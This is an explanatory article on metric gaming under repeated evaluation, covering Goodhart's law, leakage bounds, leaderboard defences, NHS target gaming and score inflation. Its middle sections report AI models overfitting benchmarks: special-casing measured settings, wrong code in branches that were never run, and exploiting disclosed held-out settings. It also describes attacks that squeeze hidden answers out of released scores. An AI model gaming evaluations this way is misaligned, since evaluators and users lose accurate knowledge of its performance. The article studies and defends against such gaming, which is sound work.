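# Metric gaming in repeated evaluation, and how recalibration and random audits reduce it

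## How a fixed evaluation rule becomes a target

Metric gaming means raising a score without a matching gain in what the score is meant to measure. For example, a school might drill its pupils on last year's exam paper, or a software company might tune its chatbot to test questions it has already seen. Gaming can occur wherever money, licences or reputation depend on a score. Using the same rule repeatedly makes gaming easier because those being evaluated have time to study the rule.

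The *true goal* is what the evaluator wants, such as good customer service. Evaluators can seldom observe it directly, so they measure and reward a *metric* that captures only part of the goal, such as the share of test questions a system answers correctly. A *threshold* is the score at which the consequence changes, such as a pass mark. A *round* is one cycle in which the evaluated party, knowing the rule, acts, receives a score, and faces the consequences.

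A metric can rise through *improvement*, which serves the true goal, or through *gaming*, which raises the metric without a matching gain in the goal. Gaming can be unintentional. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, recount OpenAI's disclosure that several standard benchmarks (public test sets for AI models) had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data. Any marks a model gains that way count as gaming.

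### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new system for managing money and credit, which Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, described as troublesome to run. Central banks elsewhere were making a similar move in those years. They could not control inflation directly, so they guided policy by whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily in the past.

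By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, partly because of the oil shock and a property boom and bust. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in his online account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), that in most countries the breakdown seemed worst for the measure the central bank had chosen. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he stated this as a law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant it as a throwaway line, and it was based on limited observation, with no deeper theory.

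Goodhart also points out that authorities want to show they met the targets they set, so manipulation doesn't always harm them, and they may go easy on it even when they can see it. Popular versions of his account leave this out.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a similar conclusion in 1976 from the evaluation of social programmes. The more a quantitative indicator is used for social decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the processes it is meant to monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote the sentence in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* and say Campbell arguably had the idea first. His claim is broader than Goodhart's because it covers damage to the activity being measured as well as to the measure. One of his cases was a remedial teaching scheme in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according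 to their pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test, which spoiled it as a measure and took up lesson time the children needed.

The sentence most people quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), which dealt with the spread of audit through British universities. Strathern was discussing examination performance, as Parker, Parsons and Azevedo note in *Goodhart’s Law*. The accounting scholar Keith Hoskin had published a near-identical line a year earlier.

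Goodhart described a tendency to collapse under pressure. Strathern's slogan is stronger, since it has a measure fail as soon as it becomes a target. Taken literally, that is false. Every learner driver treats the driving test as a target, and passing it is still evidence that a person can drive. Evaluators need to know how informative a score remains after several rounds of pressure, and the slogan doesn't help with that.

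### Four ways a metric and its goal come apart

"Goodhart's law" covers several mechanisms that call for different remedies. Manheim and Garrabrant sort them into four.

The *regressional* effect arises because a metric equals the goal plus some error, so selecting for a high metric also selects for lucky error. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) points out that height correlates with basketball skill, yet the best few players among the tallest people are unlikely to be the very tallest. Suppose true service quality averages 70 across firms with a standard deviation of 5, and the test adds an independent error averaging zero with the same standard deviation, both normally distributed. A firm that scores 80 then has an expected true quality of 75, because on average half of its lead over the mean is luck. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact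 metric.

In *extremal* Goodhart, a metric tracks the goal in the range where someone checked it, but selecting for high scores favors cases outside that range, where the relationship may not hold. For example, very tall people tend to be less well coordinated than moderately tall ones, so a basketball scout who extrapolates from ordinary heights will overrate very tall players.

In the *causal* case, the evaluator's own intervention changes the relationship between the metric and the goal, even when nobody misreads the data or cheats. For example, a planner uses a map of wind speeds to site windmills and builds so many in the windiest valley that they slow the wind.

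In the *adversarial* case, other people with their own aims respond to the metric. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it, which increased the number of snakes.

Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme is static, but we can infer how repetition affects each mechanism. Regressional error stays roughly constant. With a fixed set of questions, some of the luck becomes permanent because a firm whose system happens to match them will keep passing, but the error does not grow unless someone looks for such matches. Extremal error gets worse if each round pushes scores further beyond the range where the metric has a track record. Causal error gets worse where interventions accumulate, as when the planner adds windmills every year.

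Adversarial error gets worse even when the evaluator changes nothing, because the agents being evaluated learn. Manheim and Garrabrant note that an agent may also worsen the other kinds of error by deliberately steering into the extremes or amplifying the noise. Adversarial error is therefore the most worrying mechanism when an evaluation is repeated under a fixed rule.

### Why effort moves to what the evaluator measures

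Even workers with no intent to cheat will drift toward what an evaluation rule rewards, as the cobra breeders did. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the classic explanation. Economists had usually modelled incentive pay as a way to make people work harder at one task. Most jobs involve several tasks, so pay also determines which of them gets the worker's attention.

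Their clearest case is a builder remodelling a house. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worth nothing. How tired the builder gets depends only on his total hours, and he is content to work a certain number of hours without a bonus. Under a flat fee he does not care how he divides those hours between speed and detail, so he may as well divide them as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for punctuality, an hour spent on speed earns him extra and tires him exactly as much as an hour spent on detail. He then spends every hour on speed, and the homeowner gets a punctual job worth nothing. The best contract in this model therefore pays a flat fee with no bonus, even if the builder does not mind financial risk.

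The result is this stark only if the tasks compete for the same hours and the unmeasured one is indispensable. Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general version relaxes the first assumption. If teaching basic skills also makes reasoning easier to teach, rewarding test scores in basic skills helps both, which strengthens the case for the reward. Evaluation designers should therefore ask whether work on the measured part takes effort away from the unmeasured part or makes it easier.

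*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the same logic to AI agents. "Reward hacking" is the AI field's term for gaming by a trained system. In the paper's model, the quality of an agent's work has many dimensions, the agent has a limited amount of effort to spread across them, and the evaluation covers only some of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation signal, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. If the designer gives a dimension weight w and the evaluation gives it weight r, the agent acts as though the weight were λr + (1−λ)w. For a dimension the evaluation misses, r is 0 and the weight falls to (1−λ)w. Wang and Huang prove that the agent always puts less effort into the missed dimensions than the designer wants.

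The size of the loss depends on the case. Suppose two dimensions matter equally but only one is evaluated, with w and r both 1 and λ at one half. The agent's weights are then 1 and 0.5. If quality rises with the square root of effort, the agent splits its effort 80 to 20 where the designer would have chosen 50 to 50, but total quality falls by only about 5 per cent.

Wang and Huang call the distortion structural, not a bug that a developer can fix. Their proof supports this by showing that some distortion remains whenever λ is above zero and the evaluation is incomplete. It does not show that the distortion is large, and the distortion vanishes as λ approaches zero. They expect the problem to grow as agents acquire tools, because the number of possible tool pairs rises roughly with the square of the number of tools (45 pairs for ten tools, 190 for twenty), while evaluation budgets grow more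 slowly. Their analysis covers a single period and leaves repeated rounds to future work.

### The loop, and a certifier with forty firms

An evaluator publishes a rule, the evaluated parties respond, and the evaluator scores them. When the evaluation is repeated, the parties use what they learned from their earlier scores to respond better.

Suppose a certifier tests the customer-service systems of forty firms every quarter, using the same 100 questions each time and a pass mark of 80. Holding the certificate for a quarter is worth 10 units of money to a firm. Improving the system enough to pass on merit costs 6 units a quarter, while tuning it to the known questions costs 2.

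In the first quarter, the firms know the pass mark but have not seen the questions, so a firm that wants the certificate has to improve, which nets it 10 − 6 = 4. After that test, every firm has all 100 questions in its own logs. From the second quarter on, a firm can tune instead and net 10 − 2 = 8. A firm that does neither gets nothing. These payoffs are the same for all forty firms, and one firm's certificate doesn't reduce the value of another's, so each firm prefers tuning whatever the others do.

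The firms together spend 80 a quarter instead of the 240 that honest improvement would have cost, and their customers are no better served. The certifier sees forty passes and no failures, which looks like success, but a pass no longer distinguishes a good system from a bad one.

The gap between 8 and 4 is the *gaming rent*, which is what a firm gains by gaming instead of taking its best honest option, ignoring any risk of being caught. A firm would stay honest if better service brought it more than 4 in other ways, such as through customer loyalty, and some real firms surely are in that position. Making the certificate more valuable would not change the firm's choice, because the certificate's value of 10 appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, leaving only the cost of 2 for gaming against the cost of 6 for honest improvement.

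In later rounds, a party may know the test well enough to recognise when it is under way, as Volkswagen's engineers did. Their software detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. The US Environmental Protection Agency learned of the practice in 2015. Gasser and colleagues argue that AI shortens the feedback loop further, because benchmark results feed straight into what a model learns to optimise and no human has to understand the test. That seems right when the evaluation is part of training, but a quarterly certificate still affects the system through a firm's engineers, who need a reason to act on it.

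*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) formally models how people respond to a published scoring formula. A statistician fits the formula to unmanipulated historical data and publishes it. The next group of people can then inflate their inputs at a cost. If that cost rises with the square of the inflation, each person inflates an input in proportion to its weight in the formula. The effect on the final score is proportional to the weight squared, so doubling an input's weight quadruples the distortion it causes. The historical data don't show this distortion because nobody had a reason to manipulate them.

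A statistician who knows the costs of manipulation can anticipate the inflation and subtract it. This corrects the scores, but people keep manipulating because anyone who stopped would fall behind. In the certifier's case, if tuning added exactly 10 points to every firm's score, raising the pass mark from 80 to 90 would pass the same firms as before. But a deserving firm with a true score of 85 would fail unless it tuned too.

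Moving the threshold in this way is one of three kinds of defence. It is cheap, but firms may hold back if a good result raises the next target (the ratchet effect), and results tend to cluster at the pass mark wherever it is set (the threshold effect). A second kind varies the test, by drawing fresh questions each quarter or keeping some of them secret. This raises the cost of tuning above 2, and once it passes 6, the cost of improvement, improving is cheaper. Most of the remedies Manheim lists are of this kind, including secrecy, randomisation and choosing the metric after the fact, and he warns that they can make an evaluation less fair and transparent.

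The remaining kind of remedy is the random audit, a closer and more expensive check on a few of the firms that passed. Random audits can reduce how much of its 8 a gaming firm can expect to keep, without changing the questions or the pass mark. How often the certifier must audit depends on the gaming rent of 4 and on how much a firm loses when caught.

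## Estimating how much a reused test gives away

The certifier could try hiding its questions. Each firm would hand over its system, and the certifier would run the 100 questions on its own machines and return only a result. This would make tuning harder, but a firm could still fit its system to questions it has never seen, because each result reveals some information about the hidden answers. Information that reaches the evaluated party this way is called *leakage*.

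*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that uses only the information leaked by test scores. Suppose a test has 100 yes/no questions. An attacker who knows none of the answers fills in 100 answer sheets by flipping coins and submits them all. The attacker keeps the sheets that score 50 or more, about half of them, and combines them by majority vote on each question. These sheets average about 54 correct answers each, and the vote adds up their small advantages, so the combined sheet gets about 70 questions right. On 100 fresh questions it would get about 50 right, because it contains no knowledge of the subject.

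Blum and Hardt simulated this attack on a test with 4,000 hidden answers. They scored submissions the way Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, scored its public leaderboards. The attacker's leaderboard score improved rapidly with more submissions, while its accuracy on another 8,000 answers not used for scoring stayed at chance.

### A ceiling on the gap

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, gives a formula for the worst case. Let N be the number of test items, drawn at random from all the items the evaluator cares about. A system's true score is its average over that whole population. Let B be the distance between the lowest and highest possible scores, and let k be the amount of feedback in bits. A pass/fail result is one bit, and a score with 101 possible values is about 6.7 bits. Then, with probability at least 1 − β, no system the party submits has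 a measured score that exceeds its true score by more than

r = B × √( [(k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)] / 2N )

The proof works by counting the systems that a firm could submit. If the firm's strategy is fixed in advance, including any coin flips, its first system is the same whatever the questions turn out to be. Its second depends only on the first result, so with pass/fail results there are two possible second systems, then four possible third systems, and so on. Ten pass/fail results allow at most 1,023 systems in total, and in general k bits allow fewer than 2^(k+1).

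Every system in the tree is fixed before the certifier draws its questions, so for each one the test is an ordinary random sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that the test overrates a given system by more than r is at most exp(−2Nr²/B²). The chance that it overrates at least one system in the tree by that much is at most the sum of the separate chances (the union bound). Setting 2^(k+1) × exp(−2Nr²/B²) equal to β and solving for r gives the formula. The result holds however the firm chooses its submissions, because everything it could submit is in the tree.

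For the certifier, N is 100, B is 100 points and β can be 0.05. The ceiling depends on what a firm has learned from earlier rounds:

| Feedback | Bits | Largest gap between measured and true score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | about 14 points |
| Ten pass/fail results | 10 | about 23 points |
| Forty pass/fail results | 40 | about 40 points |
| Ten scores to the whole point | 67 | about 50 points |

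The 14 points in the top row come from luck in a small sample. Ten quarters of pass/fail results raise the ceiling by only 9 more points, while ten whole-point scores raise it by 36. If all forty firms pooled their pass/fail results, they would reach 40 bits after one quarter.

A larger test lowers the ceiling, but halving the gap takes four times as many questions. To keep the gap to 5 points, the certifier would need about 2,100 questions with ten pass/fail results, or about 10,000 with ten whole-point scores.

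These figures are upper limits, and most firms would fall far below them. They cover only information that leaks through test results. A firm that finds the questions in its own logs has learned far more than ten bits, and the formula's limit is then too loose to protect the certifier.

### How close an attack can get

Gallego also shows that the formula can't be improved much in general. Suppose customers' questions come in 24 equally common types, and a firm can make its system better at one type by making it worse at another. By chance, the certifier's test might contain six questions about refunds and three about deliveries. The firm submits a version that favours refunds over deliveries and learns only whether it beat the ordinary version. If it did, the test has more questions about refunds than about deliveries. Twelve such comparisons cover all 24 types in pairs, and the firm then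 builds a final version that favours whichever type in each pair appears more often on the test.

This version is no better for customers, because each gain on one type comes with an equal loss on another, but its measured score still rises. Say the ordinary system has a true score of 75, and the firm can raise it to 100 on a favoured type by letting it fall to 50 on a neglected one. Gallego's theorem guarantees an average gain of about 1.5 points in the measured score. Gains in his simulations were roughly 4.4 times the guaranteed amount, which would be nearly 7 points here. With that gain, the firm would score about 82 and get its certificate.

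The attack's gain and the ceiling both grow with the square root of k/N, so they differ only by a constant factor. But the attack works only if the system can recognise types of question and treat them differently. It also requires comparing two versions, which is possible when the certifier publishes scores but not when it only reports whether a firm reached 80.

### Gaming by models that nobody told to game

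Gallego's experiment shows how easily a search for higher scores finds such tricks. He used two suites of programming tasks for graphics processors, ten from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography. Three AI models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, tried to make a starting program run faster. In each round, a model received the task description, the best program so far and detailed feedback, and wrote a new version. The test software ran it on a few settings, such as particular problem sizes, and kept it only if the score improved. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the final program on a setting that the search had not used.

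No model was asked to game the test, and the task descriptions required programs that worked for all settings. In 53 runs, the final program was at least 5 per cent faster on the measured settings. In 16 of those runs, or 30 per cent, the improvement did not carry over to the held-out setting.

Gallego sorts the ways of fitting the test into four types. The speeds below are relative to the starting program.

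| Type | Cases | Example | Measured settings | Held-out setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Fast code for the measured settings, slow code for the rest | 9 | Opus 4.7 wrote special code for degree 2, the only degree measured | 8.1 times | 0.9 times |
| B. Wrong answers outside the measured settings | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro used a wrong constant in code that the search never ran | 36.5 times | wrong output |
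| C. Special code for a held-out setting that the task description disclosed | 4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote code for a hash function named in the description | 10.4 times | 15.7 times |
| D. A method that suits only the measured data | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a method for evenly spread data, and the held-out data were lopsided | 6.9 times | 1.0 times |

Types A, B and D account for 14 of the 16 failures. The other two programs were real improvements, but the held-out setting already ran close to the hardware's limit. Four more programs, those of type C, had fitted the test but passed the held-out check. Adding them to the 14 means that 18 of the 53 programs, about a third, had fitted the test in some way.

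Some overfitting to the measured settings is easy to spot. Opus 4.7 called degree 2 "the benchmark case" in its notes. In another case, Opus rewrote a shared routine and doubled the program's speed on the measured settings. The held-out setting used the routine five times as heavily, which exhausted the processor's fastest memory, and the program ran at a third of its original speed. Nothing in the code referred to any particular setting, so searching for special cases could not have revealed the problem.

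Type C arose because three of the twelve cryptography descriptions disclosed the held-out setting by mistake. Gallego then ran a controlled test of all three models on those tasks, with and without the disclosure. Four of the nine programs written with the disclosure contained special code prompted by it, and that code disappeared from all four when Gallego removed the disclosure.

The number of programs passing the held-out check barely changed, from seven of nine with the disclosure to eight of nine without it. In most cases the special code was unnecessary because a general program also did well. The exception was GPT-5.5 on a task where the held-out setting required different arithmetic. Its program ran at 2.3 times the starting speed with the disclosure and 0.68 times without it, so its earlier pass had depended on the disclosure. GPT-5.5 also wrote code for one held-out setting that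 nobody had disclosed to it. That setting was a standard size in published cryptography, and keeping a setting secret doesn't help much if it is easy to guess.

The 30 per cent figure applies only to this set-up, because Gallego used one kind of chip and ran each model once per task. When he repeated three of Opus's runs, one failed again but through a different shortcut, and in another the program's gain on the measured settings didn't recur. The grading also involved judgement. An AI grader assigned the types, and a second one, working without the first one's grades, agreed on the type in 15 of 21 cases and on whether the program had gamed the test in 18.

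The experiment also does not test the formula. Each task had only three measured settings, and ten rounds of detailed feedback came to about 1,920 bits, which puts the formula's ceiling at about 15 times the entire score range. The programs could also read which setting they were running on, so the models did not need to infer it from scores. The experiment does show that a developer who keeps whatever scores best can end up with a gamed product without intending to.

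### Releasing less information

If results leak information, an evaluator can reuse a test for longer by releasing less. Blum and Hardt's Ladder does this by ignoring small improvements. The evaluator keeps a displayed score for each participant, chooses a margin, say 5 points, and scores each new submission privately. If the submission beats the displayed score by more than the margin, the evaluator displays the new score, rounded to the nearest 5. Otherwise the old score stays up, and the participant learns only that the new version was not clearly better.

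This defeats the coin-flipping attack, which relies on many small differences between scores. It also makes the tree of possible histories much smaller. If the certifier starts every firm's display at 60, the display can rise at most eight times before it reaches 100. Over ten submissions, a firm could then arrive at fewer than 50,000 different systems, compared with about a billion billion if it saw every score to the whole point. With that count, Gallego's argument gives a worst-case gap of about 26 points instead of 50, plus up to 2.5 for rounding. This is only slightly worse than with pass/fail results, and firms still get a usable score.

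Blum and Hardt prove a limit on the Ladder's error that grows very slowly with the number of submissions. When submissions rise from 100 to 10,000, this limit grows by about a quarter, while the possible error on an ordinary leaderboard grows tenfold. They also give a version that sets its margin automatically, at roughly one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. This version showed only a small bias under the coin-flipping attack.

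To check that the Ladder doesn't distort the rankings in an honest contest, Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The order barely changed: a few neighbours in the top ten swapped places, and those changes were not statistically significant.

The Ladder could discourage gradual work, because a firm that honestly improves from 80 to 83 sees no change. Its protection assumes one account per participant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy rises in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls, so forty firms sharing results could need a test forty times as large. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, presents both a new attack on the original method and a randomised version with a better guarantee.

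The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and five colleagues introduced the other classical remedy, the reusable holdout, in 2015. A *holdout* is test material that the evaluator keeps back to check scores on material the party already knows. Dwork's group wanted to solve a wider problem in statistics, which Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) illustrates with Freedman's paradox. An analyst picks the variables that seem related to an outcome, fits a model to them and runs a standard significance test on the same data. The model can look convincing even if the data are pure noise, because the test doesn't correct for the way the analyst picked the variables.

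The algorithm in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) is called Thresholdout. For the certifier, it would work like this:

1. The certifier publishes a practice set and keeps a holdout of similar questions secret.
2. When a firm submits a system, the certifier scores it on both sets.
3. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, say 8 points, the certifier reports the practice score. The firm could have worked this out itself, so it learns almost nothing about the holdout.
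4. If they differ by more, the certifier reports the holdout score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the certifier stops answering and needs a new holdout.

The certifier also adds noise to the threshold and to the comparison, so that a firm can't find the exact cut-off by trial and error. A firm that scored 85 on practice and 82 on the holdout would be told 85. A firm that scored 95 and 75 would be told something like 76, and would know that it had fitted the practice set.

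The noise provides *differential privacy*, a guarantee that swapping any one holdout question would barely change the probability of any answer the certifier gives. A firm therefore can't learn much about individual questions, however it chooses its submissions. But the holdout has only 100 questions, and noise strong enough to protect them could easily hide the difference between a pass and a fail.

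Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, compared several defences against an attacker that saw only a numerical score from a fixed, hidden set of test items. With no defence, the attacker won in all 20 runs, and its apparent gain exceeded its true gain by about twice what their theory allows for honest sampling error. Four defences kept the excess within that allowance: the Ladder, rounding the score, scoring each submission on a fresh random subset, and releasing a score only once. Rounding is by far the simplest of these, and a certifier could adopt it immediately.

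### Submitting many entries and publishing the best

A developer can exploit luck without learning anything about the test. If it submits 27 equally good systems with independent errors, the highest score will be about two standard errors too high on average. On the certifier's test, the standard error is about 4.5 points for a system with a true score of 72, so the best of 27 such systems would score about 81 and pass.

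The number 27 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks AI models by asking members of the public to choose between two anonymous answers. The researchers found that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred, and that Meta tested 27 before it released its Llama 4 models.

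To see how much luck affected the scores, they submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because picking the best of many entries works by exploiting such noise.

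LMArena's objection to the size of the claimed effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, which can't both describe the same simulation. LMArena notes that such figures depend on how much the simulation assumes the versions vary. LMArena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. Luck alone would produce close to that if the standard error were 5 points, and testing 27 versions would then gain about 10. The identical copies had margins of error about twice as wide, so with as few votes as they received, the gain from 27 versions would be about 20 points, enough to overtake several models.

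LMArena also argues that the bias fades because the public keeps voting after a model's release. It promised that if a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. This is a sound remedy for a leaderboard with a steady supply of new votes, but it wouldn't help a certifier that gathers no new evidence because it reuses the same 100 questions.

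If the versions differ in quality, some of the gain from choosing the best one is real improvement, and LMArena says it is good to help companies find their best models. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, objects that letting companies withhold poor scores gives them a strong incentive to game the leaderboard and deprives the public of useful information about their record. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and capping the number of private versions, for example at three at a time. The certifier could easily adopt both rules. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on it.

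Private testing showed companies the questions that users asked their models, as well as the scores. Singh and colleagues trained otherwise similar models on different mixtures of data. As the share of data from Chatbot Arena rose from 0 to 70 per cent, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not apply to the live leaderboard.

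### Image benchmarks that survived years of reuse

The worst case is a poor guide to what happened in image recognition, where researchers competed for about a decade on the same two public test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. More than 15,000 papers report CIFAR-10 results. If each had leaked just one 10-bit score, Gallego's ceiling for CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images would be more than twice the score range, so the formula gives no useful limit.

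In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked for the effects of reuse by building new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new sets was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet. The pattern across models suggests a cause other than reuse, although reuse could also produce drops like these.

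Later models tended to lose less accuracy on the new tests than earlier ones, whereas they should have lost the most if reuse were to blame, because they came out of more rounds of tuning against the old tests. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. The order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover almost the original ImageNet scores by choosing the easiest images from their candidates.

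Blum and Hardt had suggested that reuse might do so little harm partly because researchers who use a test only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect running the Ladder on themselves. This takes restraint, and a firm with a certificate at stake has less reason to show it.

Stable rankings would also not help the certifier much, because it uses a pass mark. The best ImageNet model in the study scored 82.9 per cent on the old test and 72.2 per cent on the new one. It still ranked among the top three, but with a pass mark of 80 it would have passed the old test and failed the new one.

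Moritz Hardt, who co-developed the Ladder, draws a similar distinction in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. He argues that benchmarks are mainly useful for ranking models, because rankings carry over from one data set to another and absolute scores don't. He thinks rankings are less reliable for language models. These train on huge amounts of web text, so nobody outside the developer knows how much a model's training has prepared it for a test, and a worse model may rank higher because it was better prepared. Many current benchmarks also combine scores from many tasks into one ranking, and adding weak models to the comparison can then change the order at the top.

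Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable. He proposes correcting for unequal preparation by training every model on the same practice material just before the test. The certifier could similarly give all forty firms the same practice questions, provided it then tested them on different ones.

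## Telling gaming from improvement

After a few quarters, the certifier has seen all forty firms pass every time, as it would if they had all truly improved. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe four possible situations when a party reports that it met a target: performance is good everywhere, performance is good only where it is measured, the party met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or the party missed the target and altered the data. The certifier can't tell these situations apart from reported results alone.

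Before changing the rule, an evaluator can look for gaming by plotting results around the threshold, comparing them with an independent source, giving a second test that carries no consequences, and closely inspecting a random sample of cases. England's National Health Service (NHS) is an example of what these checks can find. From 2001 the government gave each English health organisation, known as a trust, an annual star rating, which combined about 50 kinds of targets into one published score. Managers of trusts with poor results risked public shaming and dismissal. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland neither published such ratings nor tied rewards and penalties to performance in this way.

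### Bunching at the threshold

One target required ambulance trusts to reach 75 per cent of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Journey times depend on distance and traffic, so a chart of response times should tail off unevenly, with no spike at eight minutes. Some trusts' charts had one, which strongly suggests that staff had recorded responses of between eight and nine minutes as within eight. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the health inspectorate, found evidence that staff in a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" times to bring them under eight minutes.

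The certifier can run the same check by counting the firms just above and just below its pass mark. Suppose 12 firms score 80 or 81 and only one scores 78 or 79. If scores were spread smoothly, each of these 13 firms would be about equally likely to pass or fail, and 12 or more would pass by chance about once in 600 times.

Such a split doesn't prove gaming, because a firm that works honestly until it reaches 80 and then stops produces the same pattern. The ambulance spike is stronger evidence because no crew can control a journey that precisely. Waiting times in hospital accident and emergency (A&E) departments also peaked at their four-hour target, though less sharply. Staff there can choose whom to see next, so the peak could come from hurrying patients who were close to the limit. Those patients really did wait less, but sicker people who had just arrived may have waited longer.

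A smooth chart doesn't rule out gaming, because a firm that tunes its system to known questions may score 95 and leave no bump at the pass mark of 80. Checking for a bump also requires the underlying scores, not just a list of passes and failures.

### Comparing reports with an independent source

According to official figures for 2004–05, 96 per cent of A&E patients were seen within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey reported being seen that quickly.

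Gaming may not account for all of this gap, because patients may misremember or count from a different starting point. The National Audit Office, which audits central government spending, found weaknesses in how hospitals recorded the time patients spent in A&E. Doctors also reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. Even accurate figures from such a period can misrepresent the rest of the year.

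Changes over time are easier to interpret, because differences in definition should stay roughly constant. In the 2002–03 survey, 69 per cent of patients reported being seen within four hours, and that share rose by 8 points in two years. Whether the official figures improved faster depends on the starting point. The National Audit Office put the share at 77 per cent in 2002, which would mean a gain of 19 points by 2004–05. But official figures for 2002–03 showed 139 of 158 hospital trusts seeing 90 per cent of patients in time, which would mean that the gap between official figures and patients' reports was already wide and barely changed. Either way, the survey supports the claim that waits fell, but not that almost nobody waited more than four hours.

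An independent source helps only if it covers the part of the true goal that has suffered. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Staff reports of clinical incidents showed that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and Bevan and Hood think this is probably an undercount. A survey of new patients' waiting times would not have revealed this harm. The certifier should likewise look at what its questions leave out, such as complaints that take several conversations to resolve.

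### Comparing high-stakes and low-stakes tests

Education researchers use the term *score inflation* for a rise in test scores that exceeds the rise in learning. They usually look for it by giving pupils a second test on the same subject that has no consequences for the school.

Daniel Koretz and three colleagues published an early example in 1991. When a large school district replaced one standardised mathematics test with another, average third-grade scores fell by about half a school year, then recovered over the next few years. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of pupils, who did about half a year worse on it than pupils had when it was the district's official test. Much of what the scores had measured was preparation for the particular test in use.

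Koretz and Sheila Barron later compared Kentucky's state test, which carried rewards and penalties for schools, with a national test that carried neither. Between 1992 and 1996, mathematics gains were more than three times as large on the state test as on the national one. Kentucky's pupils also improved on the national test, so the state test gains reflected both real improvement and score inflation.

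This kind of comparison has two weaknesses. Pupils may not try as hard when a test doesn't count, and two tests may cover different material for good reasons. In 2010 Koretz and Anton Béguin proposed *self-monitoring assessments* to deal with the problem of effort. These official tests include a few audit questions, which cover the same material as the routine questions but in forms that coaching on past papers doesn't help with. Pupils can't easily tell which questions are which, so they try equally hard on all of them. If scores rise faster on the routine questions than on the audit questions, the difference is an estimate of the inflation.

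Suppose a firm's official score with the certifier rises from 75 to 90, while its score on fresh questions rises from 75 to 80. At face value, a third of the gain is real. But the difference between two scores on 100 questions each has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so a gap of 10 is weak evidence against any one firm. Across forty firms, the standard error of the average gap falls to about 1 point, if each firm gets its own random draw of fresh questions. If they all get the same set and it happens to be harder, every firm will appear to have gamed the metric.

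For AI systems, a held-out test can tell gaming from improvement, and Gallego's held-out settings exposed programs whose code contained nothing suspicious. In *EvilGenie*, however, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that an AI judge was already highly effective at spotting clear-cut cheating on programming problems, and that held-out tests added very little. They had deliberately made cheating easy, which probably made much of it visible in the code, and Gallego's result is a reason not to rely on reading the code alone.

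### Inspecting a random sample

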